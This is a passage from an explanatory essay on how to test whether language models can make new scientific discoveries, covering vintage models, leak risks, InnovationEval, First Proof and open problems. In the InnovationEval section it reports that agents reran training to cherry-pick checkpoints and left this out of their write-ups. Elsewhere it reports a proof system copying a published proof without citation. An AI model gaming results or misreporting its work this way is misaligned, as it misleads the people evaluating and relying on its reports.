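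### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained a second model with Talkie's architecture and the same amount of computing on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, to find out how much the old text limits Talkie's performance. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

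They also measured how surprising later history is to Talkie. They took almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated, for each one,

bits per byte = −ln *P*(text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where *P*(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. A description of 100 bytes with a probability of e^(−83) scores 83 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.2. The more unexpected the text, the higher the score.

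Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In a similar test by TypewriterLM's developers, vintage models' scores rose around their cutoffs, while those of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat.

This supports the claim that the cutoffs mostly hold, but is weak evidence about foresight. A model might assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast because of the word "television", even if it could have predicted something similar. TypewriterLM's developers also found that the measure can't rule out leaks.

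The programming test comes closer to requiring something new. No digital computer existed in 1930, so Levine and colleagues showed vintage models of several sizes a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins, which were trained on web text that included code, but they improved slowly with size.

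All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the example program encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. When asked for the matching decoder, the model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It might have, but a one-sign change could also turn up by chance in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made other single-character changes would help to settle the question.

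### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tested whether a vintage model would arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. The model, Machina Mirabilis, which TypewriterLM's developers call GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It would have to discover more than the model in Hassabis's proposal, because its training text predates all of Einstein's work.

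Hla gave the model descriptions of effects that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which later led to general relativity. Einstein thought of it only in 1907, so it contains part of the answer.

A few answers were interesting. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. 张 considers this close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of separate packets of energy, called light quanta.

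It is only part of that idea. Einstein said that each packet carries an energy *hf*, where *f* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant. An electron that needs energy *W* to escape the metal therefore leaves with at most

*E* = *hf* − *W*.

Brighter light of the same colour should free more electrons without making any of them faster, which an experimenter can check. This prediction does not follow from the claim that light comes in pulses.

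The model may also have taken the idea of pulses from its training text. In 1896 and 1897 the physicist George Stokes argued that X-rays were a multitude of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Applying that idea to the photoelectric effect would still be a useful step, but it would recombine existing ideas, as Swanson did with fish oil, rather than introduce a new concept.

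Most of the model's answers failed. It could write plausible-sounding physics, but according to 张 it usually imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the effects were related. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are incapable of such leaps in principle, but a model this weak is a poor test of that claim.

The successes are also hard to interpret because GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that modern models had written freely. Even if those answers never mentioned quantum theory, the model could have learned modern habits of explanation from them that its pre-1900 text would not have supplied. Giving the same prompts to a version that had learned to converse only from old text would show how much this mattered.

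### Models for every year

Economists and social scientists want vintage models so they can test forecasts on past news and share prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that telling a modern model to ignore later events doesn't help. Several groups have therefore trained a separate model for each year.

*A Language Model from 1913* lists the main families of language models trained only on old text. For finance, researchers have built models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. These use roughly 100 billion tokens per year, and the largest have 4 billion parameters. StoriesLM, which was trained on American newspapers, has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 but only 110 million parameters. A team of economic historians trained Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

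A tester can ask a series of models with successive cutoff years the same question and see when the answer changes. If a model with a cutoff several years before an idea was published could suggest that idea, the result would be more informative than one success at a single cutoff. The tester would still need to check that the earlier collections contained no later documents.

*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) presents such a series for science, with a model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The models turn papers and patents into lists of numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. Other programs can use these lists to search the literature or predict citations, but the models don't write text. Each model has 149 million parameters and was trained on papers, patents and educational web pages up to its year.

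#### The tokenizer

Gebhart and Funk point out that later information can enter before training begins, through the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A common type starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so frequent words end up as one piece and rare words as several.

A tokenizer built on modern text has a vocabulary that reflects modern usage. It might have a single piece for "blockchain", which a tokenizer built on text from 1990 would split into "block" and "chain". A model with a 1990 cutoff would then have a piece in its vocabulary for a concept that didn't exist yet. Gebhart and Funk avoid this by building a new 50,368-piece tokenizer for each year, using papers and patents up to that year. TypewriterLM's developers also built their own 32,000-piece tokenizer from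 their historical text.

This leak is probably much smaller than the one from a misdated journal. The vocabulary shows that a term will become common, but not what it means or why it matters. If the term never occurs in the training text, the model learns nothing about the vocabulary piece for it. The effect is likely to matter more for systems like SciTBERT, which may later have to compare documents that contain the new term.

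Because SciTBERT's 2015 and 2020 models have separate tokenizers and were trained separately, the numbers they give to a paper are not comparable. A researcher can't simply subtract one model's numbers from the other's to measure how a field has changed.

#### Citations and publication delays

Citations can also leak later information. Developers often train models of this kind to give similar numbers to papers that are close together in the citation network. If a 2014 paper and a 2015 paper are close only because a 2022 review cited both, the model learns a connection that nobody had made in 2015. Gebhart and Funk include a citation in a given year's network only if both documents existed by then. The full 2025 network has 28.1 million papers, 8.1 million patents and 642 million citations.

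Gebhart and Funk date a patent's text by the year of the application. US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so the 2015 model may have learned from documents that other inventors could not read until 2017. This fits their aim of excluding text that nobody could have written by the cutoff. Someone testing for discovery would need to use the publication date, because the test depends on what was public.

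Despite these restrictions, the SciTBERT models generally matched or beat earlier models of similar size that had no date limits. This is encouraging for tests of recent science, where there is plenty of text, but it doesn't directly apply to a 1911 cutoff, where there is much less.

### What a failure shows

Vintage models are weak even at ordinary tasks. TypewriterLM's developers tested several of them on an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice school science questions, and on choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

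| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
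| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

GPT-1900, the model that Hla asked to find relativity, did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. On everyday scenes, Talkie scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B scored far higher than all of them, though it is tiny compared with the models that produced new mathematics in 2026.

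The failure of such a model says very little about whether language models can make discoveries. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a good enough model could find relativity from old text. If a model the size of GPT-1900 would fail 99% of the time even when the answer is yes, and always when it is no, then a failure lowers the tester's estimate to

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%.

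A success would be much more informative, provided that the tester could rule out a leak.

Part of the vintage models' weakness comes from the language of the tests. TypewriterLM's developers had a modern model rewrite about 2,000 of the everyday scenes in a pre-1800 style and setting. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and GPT-1900's from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which left the ranking unchanged. A physics problem in modern English would put a vintage model at a similar disadvantage.

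A modern twin could help testers interpret a vintage model's failure. The twin was trained on text about relativity, so if it can't explain the theory or use it to solve a simple problem, a vintage model of the same size has no realistic chance of inventing it. If the twin does both easily and the vintage model fails, the failure is less likely to be due to small size, though discovering the theory is still harder than explaining or applying it.

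#### Making vintage models stronger

The shortage of old text limits how large a vintage model can usefully be. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, Talkie's 260 billion tokens suit a model of 13 billion parameters, which is its actual size, while the 22 billion tokens behind Machina Mirabilis suit a model of only about 1 billion parameters. FineWeb-Edu, which contains only educational pages from the modern web, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

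Developers can get more out of a limited supply of old text by training on it more than once. TypewriterLM's developers trained it on 54 billion tokens about 2.6 times over. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that their own collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They were also training a model at the level of GPT-3, from 2020, which they hoped to release that summer. To expand the collection, they plan to use better character-recognition software that has not learned modern facts, and to add text in other languages. For general relativity, adding German text would probably help more than another hundred billion tokens of English newspapers.

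Another possibility is to train on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. A modern model can introduce later knowledge even when it avoids later words. Using a vintage model keeps the facts within the cutoff, but the text also reproduces that model's mistakes. TypewriterLM's self-written questions are a small example of the vintage approach, though they taught it to follow instructions rather than to do physics. Worked mathematics problems might be safer than prose, since a program can check them without any twentieth-century knowledge. However, the person who chooses the problems could still favour the mathematics that relativity turned out to need.

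A later cutoff also provides more text, but it changes which discoveries can be used as tests. Hassabis's test doesn't work for Talkie, because general relativity was already in books and newspapers by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions and ideas that came soon afterwards, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what a machine can compute, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. With a cutoff in the 2010s, a developer could use most of the early web and train a far stronger model. The remaining discoveries would be recent, so testers would have less time to learn which of the model's unmatched ideas were right.

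## Research tasks whose answers are new, unpublished or unknown

Vintage models are too weak to show much about discovery, and the strongest models have been trained on much of what people have published. To test a strong model, evaluators need an answer that it cannot have read. They can use a method published after the model's cutoff, results that researchers have kept private, or a problem that nobody has solved. In the tests below, the model also has to do the research itself, by running experiments or writing a proof.

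### A training method from after the cutoff

In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI used a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique by which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, had to invent a technique for the same stage of training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the test's first results.

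Each model worked as an agent, choosing an idea, programming it, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They started from an existing method that already worked well. The result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

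If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 53.5 would get 35%. Any technique with the same gain would earn the same score, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's idea matches SDPO. That judgment was the weak point of the tests on hypotheses and research questions.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier techniques that Sol had learned in training. Owen's longer report of the same name (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

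The agents' own write-ups gave a much better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results. If a method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average, so even a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

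By the time Epoch AI published the results, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, which would make the holdout invalid for them. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't name the method, but it had searched the supplied code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments.

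Those later runs don't test discovery, but they help explain the earlier ones. Even agents that remembered the method or had the paper didn't match the method's published score. Getting a known idea to work was also hard, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain Sol's 15%. Because the test covers only one discovery, it can't show how the agents would do on an easier one.

### Two unpublished research questions

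If the answer is still private, a newer model can't have learned it from the published paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the input to a tabular-data model no longer resembles data the model can handle.

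Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use, extra GPU credits and full web access. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost entirely without help, but their judgement was much worse. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial data sets, abandoned them within ten hours, and presented the negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

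The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and kept the same approach.

Both reviewers noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers themselves had started with. A test that only compared proposals with the finished papers might therefore have given the agents a good score, even though the research they went on to do was poor.

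The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind peer review would avoid this bias, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS, the AI conference to which the authors had submitted both papers, reviewed the same submissions twice, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

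### First Proof

Mathematicians can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a paper deserves publication. First Proof, a project that began in February 2026, tests AI systems on results that mathematicians have proved in their own work but not published. Many of these results are lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove a larger one.

#### The first batch

On 5 February the organisers of First Proof posted ten problems, kept the answers encrypted and gave everyone a week to solve them. In the organisers' own trials, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, as Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The Harvard Mathematics Department counts at least six problems solved by all the AI entries together. That figure doesn't show what the models could do alone, because OpenAI's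 entries had feedback from human experts, and OpenAI says that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

Two of the ten answers were also partly or wholly public already. A nearly identical proof existed for the ninth problem, one of the two that public models had solved. For the first problem, an archived copy of the website of its author, Martin Hairer, contained a sketch of a proof, but the models could not fill in the gaps. The organisers had tried the questions on language models beforehand to check that no answers were available, but had missed both.

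#### The second batch

The organisers then made the rules much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submit problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They may not discuss a problem with an AI system unless the provider keeps no record of the conversation.
2. They try each problem on several models under that condition. Two candidates dropped out here because their answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
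3. Another expert checks the human proof.
4. First Proof runs every AI system itself. Each gets 24 hours and no human help.
5. Two or three referees grade each proof without knowing which system wrote it. A proof passes if it is essentially flawless or needs only minor revisions.

ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was the best of the four systems. It runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but can call other companies' models when it fails to make progress. It solved six or seven of the ten problems, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are ranges because a few proofs were on the border between needing minor and major revisions.

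The answer to one First Proof problem was private, but the proof of a closely related result was public. In 2025 Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a paper Möbius band (a strip with a half twist, joined at the ends) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for the same bound on a different kind of surface, made of triangles whose sides change length. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, using the same labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, and did not cite it.

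Recognising that the old proof applied, and converting it, is useful mathematical work, but it is far easier than starting from nothing. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

Other problems gave better evidence of new ideas. One system answered a question about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed heat equation. Its approach differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

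#### The third batch

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, this time with human proofs that ran up to 12 pages. Referees scored the correctness of each solution from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Problems left blank scored zero. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, a proof with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so submitting it is better than leaving the problem blank only if *p* is above one half.

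The scores in the table come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Models it uses | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (submitted five) |
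| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof's press release (2026). Adding software around a model doesn't always help, since MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone.

The press release doesn't mention any solution that turned out to be public already. But ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean could search the web, so they could have found related results, as the earlier systems did with Schwartz's proof. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Poor citation makes novelty hard to judge, because readers can't see which steps came from published work.

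ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, but every batch has different problems. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of nine runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The organisers choose problems that resist a standard approach, so these systems would probably score higher on ordinary lemmas.

Every problem also comes with a precise statement, and the systems can infer that a fairly short proof exists, which someone working on an unsolved problem doesn't know. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

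### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no known answer to leak, but it also has no reference solution, so graders have to judge each attempt on its own. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) takes this approach with 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Its first study tested seven systems or settings and collected four reviews of each of the 574 submissions, for a total of 2,296. Such a benchmark shrinks as models improve. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that FrontierMath, another collection, has removed some of its open problems because they are no longer open.

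#### Results from autumn 2026

Outside these benchmarks, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

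Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in the field. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version the next day.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*),

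determinant = *ad* − *bc*,  permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

The determinant and permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix are both sums of *n*! products, and only the signs differ. The determinant's signs allow a shortcut that takes roughly *n*³ additions and multiplications. The new theorem shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

No model could have recalled a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because none existed, even though experts had looked for one for more than forty years. These results show that current models can produce major mathematics that nobody had written down. They don't show how often a model succeeds, since a company may announce only its successes. The October release is more informative because it gives the approximate number of problems tried.

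Starting from a list of problems also limits this selection. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models were not just searching for exceptions. The count still doesn't include the number of attempts. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

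#### Why proofs are easier to score

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP are written in Lean, a language for expressing mathematics as code. The author writes the theorem and each step of the proof, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones, without comparing the proof to anyone else's.

A proof checker removes the problem of accidental matches because it rejects every wrong proof, even if a model makes thousands of attempts. The number of attempts still affects the cost and the estimated success rate.

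Empirical claims can't be checked this way. Swanson's idea about fish oil could not be tested until there was a clinical trial, and a laboratory result can come out differently when someone repeats the experiment.

After Lean checks a proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For a well-known problem, this is usually much less work than reading the proof. But Lean can't check whether somebody had already proved the result.

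### When an unpublished answer is available anyway

#### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE. Weil deleted the post.

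The mistake came from the word "open", which on Bloom's site meant that Bloom knew of no solution. Some Erdős problems are so obscure that a solution can go unnoticed for decades, and its author may not know that Erdős posed the problem. Google's Gemini later found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of them, as Howlett (2026) describes in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

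By February 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model wrote an original proof with little human input. A count of newly "solved" problems can therefore include both existing solutions and new ones. Experts are much less likely to have overlooked a solution to a famous problem such as VP ≠ VNP, because so many of them have looked for one.

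#### The phage-tail hypothesis

Sometimes the answer is unpublished but most of its parts have been published. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not published. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside particles like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers asked how the same piece could turn up in many species when a phage usually infects only a few.

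The particles need tails from phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The team had found that the particles can use tails from different phages and so reach different species. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after about two days of work, while the researchers had worked on the problem for years.

But the system had an important head start. In 2023 the same team had reported, in the title of a paper, that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. Le Page (2025) reports in the *New Scientist* article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* that the co-scientist had received this paper. At the time, the researchers thought that the tails had to come from phages in the same cell, so the main remaining step was to drop that restriction. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces of the answer had been published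 separately and that the system had put them together.

The full answer was not public, so the system could not have recalled it. The test measured how well the system could take the last step from a paper it had been given, which is a much smaller achievement than solving the whole problem in two days. Giving the same documents to other biologists, or to a weaker model, would have shown how hard that step was.

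#### The CRISPR-like enzymes

An AI company can also receive private work through its own product. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but its function was still unknown in early October.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users'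 conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen team's conversations did not reach the agents through training or through the biology team. That doesn't answer Mestre's point about human guidance, because a researcher who already suspected where to look could have steered the agents there. The two groups may also have found the same system independently, since anyone could have found it in the DNA. The agents' full instructions and logs would show how much people directed the search. First Proof's rule against discussing a problem with an AI system that keeps records would have prevented the question about users' conversations.

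## Whether a correct answer shows insight or retrieval

Nobody disputed that the phage-tail hypothesis was right, but it was unclear how much of it the AI system had worked out itself. The same question arises whenever a model passes a temporal holdout.

### Five explanations of a pass

A model can reach a correct answer in at least five ways:

- Recall: the model read the answer in training and remembers it. Claude could do this for many of Fezzi's cancer trials.
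- Finding a near-copy: the exact answer is new, but the model knows or finds something almost the same. ProofCouncil solved one First Proof problem by adapting a published proof about Möbius bands.
- Joining known pieces: every part is in print, but nobody has put the parts together. Swanson did this with fish oil and Raynaud's disease.
- Inference from evidence: the model works out a rule that no text states. From astronomical measurements, Johannes Kepler inferred that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun.
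- Forming a new concept: the answer needs an idea that existing theories have no place for, such as Einstein's claim that there is no universal time.

If the cutoff is clean, the model cannot have recalled the answer or drawn on a near-copy that appeared after the cutoff. It could still have drawn on an older near-copy in its training text, combined known pieces, inferred a rule or formed a concept.

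Comparing a model's formula with the historical one may not settle which of these happened. In special relativity, an observer moving at speed *v* measures the time of an event as

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *t* and *x* are the time and position that a stationary observer measures and *c* is the speed of light. According to Zahavy, the mathematician Henri Poincaré already used *t*′ but called it "fictitious time", while Einstein treated it as time itself. A grader who checked only the formula would give both the same mark.

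A system that can combine earlier ideas may not be able to make other kinds of discovery. For *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), three chemistry PhD students split 51 leading papers into a background, a few inspirations and a hypothesis. The system reproduced the main innovation of many of the papers, and the developers controlled the dates to rule out recall. But splitting the papers this way assumes that each hypothesis combines earlier ideas.

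Near-copies are the hardest to exclude, because a tester would have to search all of the model's training data. Mossel (2026) argues that claims of new science by language models are not properly scientific, partly because nobody can search that data to check that a finding is new. The objection is serious for obscure results such as the Erdős problems, but much weaker for a famous problem such as VP ≠ VNP.

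### Ideas that circulate before publication

Unlike an election result, an idea usually has no date before which nobody could have known it. Researchers give talks, post early drafts and write to colleagues, so parts of a discovery can be in the training text long before the paper credited with it.

Discoveries also tend to come from several people at about the same time, because they read the same literature and work on the same problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and their work was presented together in 1858. If two people could reach an idea separately, most of what they needed was probably already available.

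General relativity had precursors of this kind. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory. According to Zahavy, Grossmann identified the right measure of curvature and derived a quantity nearly identical to the one in the final equations. They rejected it because they wrongly thought it contradicted Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. By late 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the answer.

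To arrive at general relativity, a model with a 1914 cutoff might need only to find the mistake in a published argument, while a model with a 1911 cutoff would also have to realise that gravity is curved geometry. Testers can search the text from before the cutoff for partial versions of the answer and give credit only for what the model adds.

### The tester's hindsight

A tester who knows the answer can make the task much easier without letting in a single later document.

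Testers choose targets they know can be reached, which already helps the model. A physicist in 1911 did not know whether a better theory of gravity was within reach, but a tester who picks general relativity does. A prompt can reveal even more. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reinvent Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. The task stated how quickly the method had to run, so the models knew that a method that fast existed.

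A tester can also make a discovery much easier by choosing which clues to supply. Suppose a scientist of the time had 40 facts that might matter, and the discovery depended on three of them. There are 9,880 ways to choose three facts from 40, and a tester who supplies only the relevant three has made that choice for the model. The Machina Mirabilis prompts included help of this kind when they described Einstein's thought experiment about the lift.

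The tester also knows when to stop, and can reject a model's wrong answers until the right one appears. This gives the model information that Einstein never had, because nobody could tell him that his 1913 equations were wrong during the two years he worked from them. Testers could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and making the model commit to one answer. They could also include questions whose most promising answer turned out to be false. For example, astronomers once proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but the planet didn't exist.

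### How much one pass should change a belief

The risk of a leak strongly affects what a pass means, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can make a certain discovery. If the answer hasn't leaked, a model that can make the discovery passes the test 60% of the time, and a model that can't never passes. If the answer has leaked, the leak alone produces a pass 90% of the time.

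Let *ℓ* be the chance of a leak. A capable model with a leak fails only if its own attempt and the leak both fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the time. The pass rates are therefore

*P*(pass | can) = 0.6(1 − *ℓ*) + 0.96*ℓ*,
*P*(pass | can't) = 0.9*ℓ*.

Bayes' rule gives the tester's new belief:

0.1 × *P*(pass | can) / [0.1 × *P*(pass | can) + 0.9 × *P*(pass | can't)].

| Chance of a leak | Pass rate if the model can | Pass rate if it can't | Belief after a pass |
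|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.8% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 30% | 70.8% | 27.0% | 23% |

With these numbers, a higher risk of a leak makes a pass less informative, but a failure lowers the belief from 10% to about 4% in both cases.

Testing a second discovery helps only if its leaks are independent of the first. If the same ability covers both discoveries and each has its own 30% chance of a leak, two passes raise the probability that the model has this ability to 43%. But if a single fault would leak both answers, such as a library catalogue with wrong dates, two passes leave the probability at 19%, lower than after one pass, because a perfect record is more typical of a leak than of a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

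Even without leaks, a test on one famous discovery, such as general relativity, has a sample size of one. If the model passes once, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Repeating the test a hundred times would show how reliably the model finds general relativity, but not how often it would make other discoveries.

Testing a model on only one discovery can be misleading, because success can vary widely from one discovery to another. Zhao and colleagues tried to make three models forget 20 well-known algorithms and then reinvent them. The models reinvented Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, in 83% to 98% of attempts, but they never reinvented Strassen's method for multiplying matrices.

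### Zahavy's argument and the replies

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy argues that language models cannot form the kind of concept that general relativity required. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. It has four steps:

1. Induction can't account for general relativity, because there was almost no data to explain. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, and the only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to reduce.
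2. Deduction can't account for it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the axioms were what Einstein lacked.
3. Einstein therefore needed abduction. He imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing locally.
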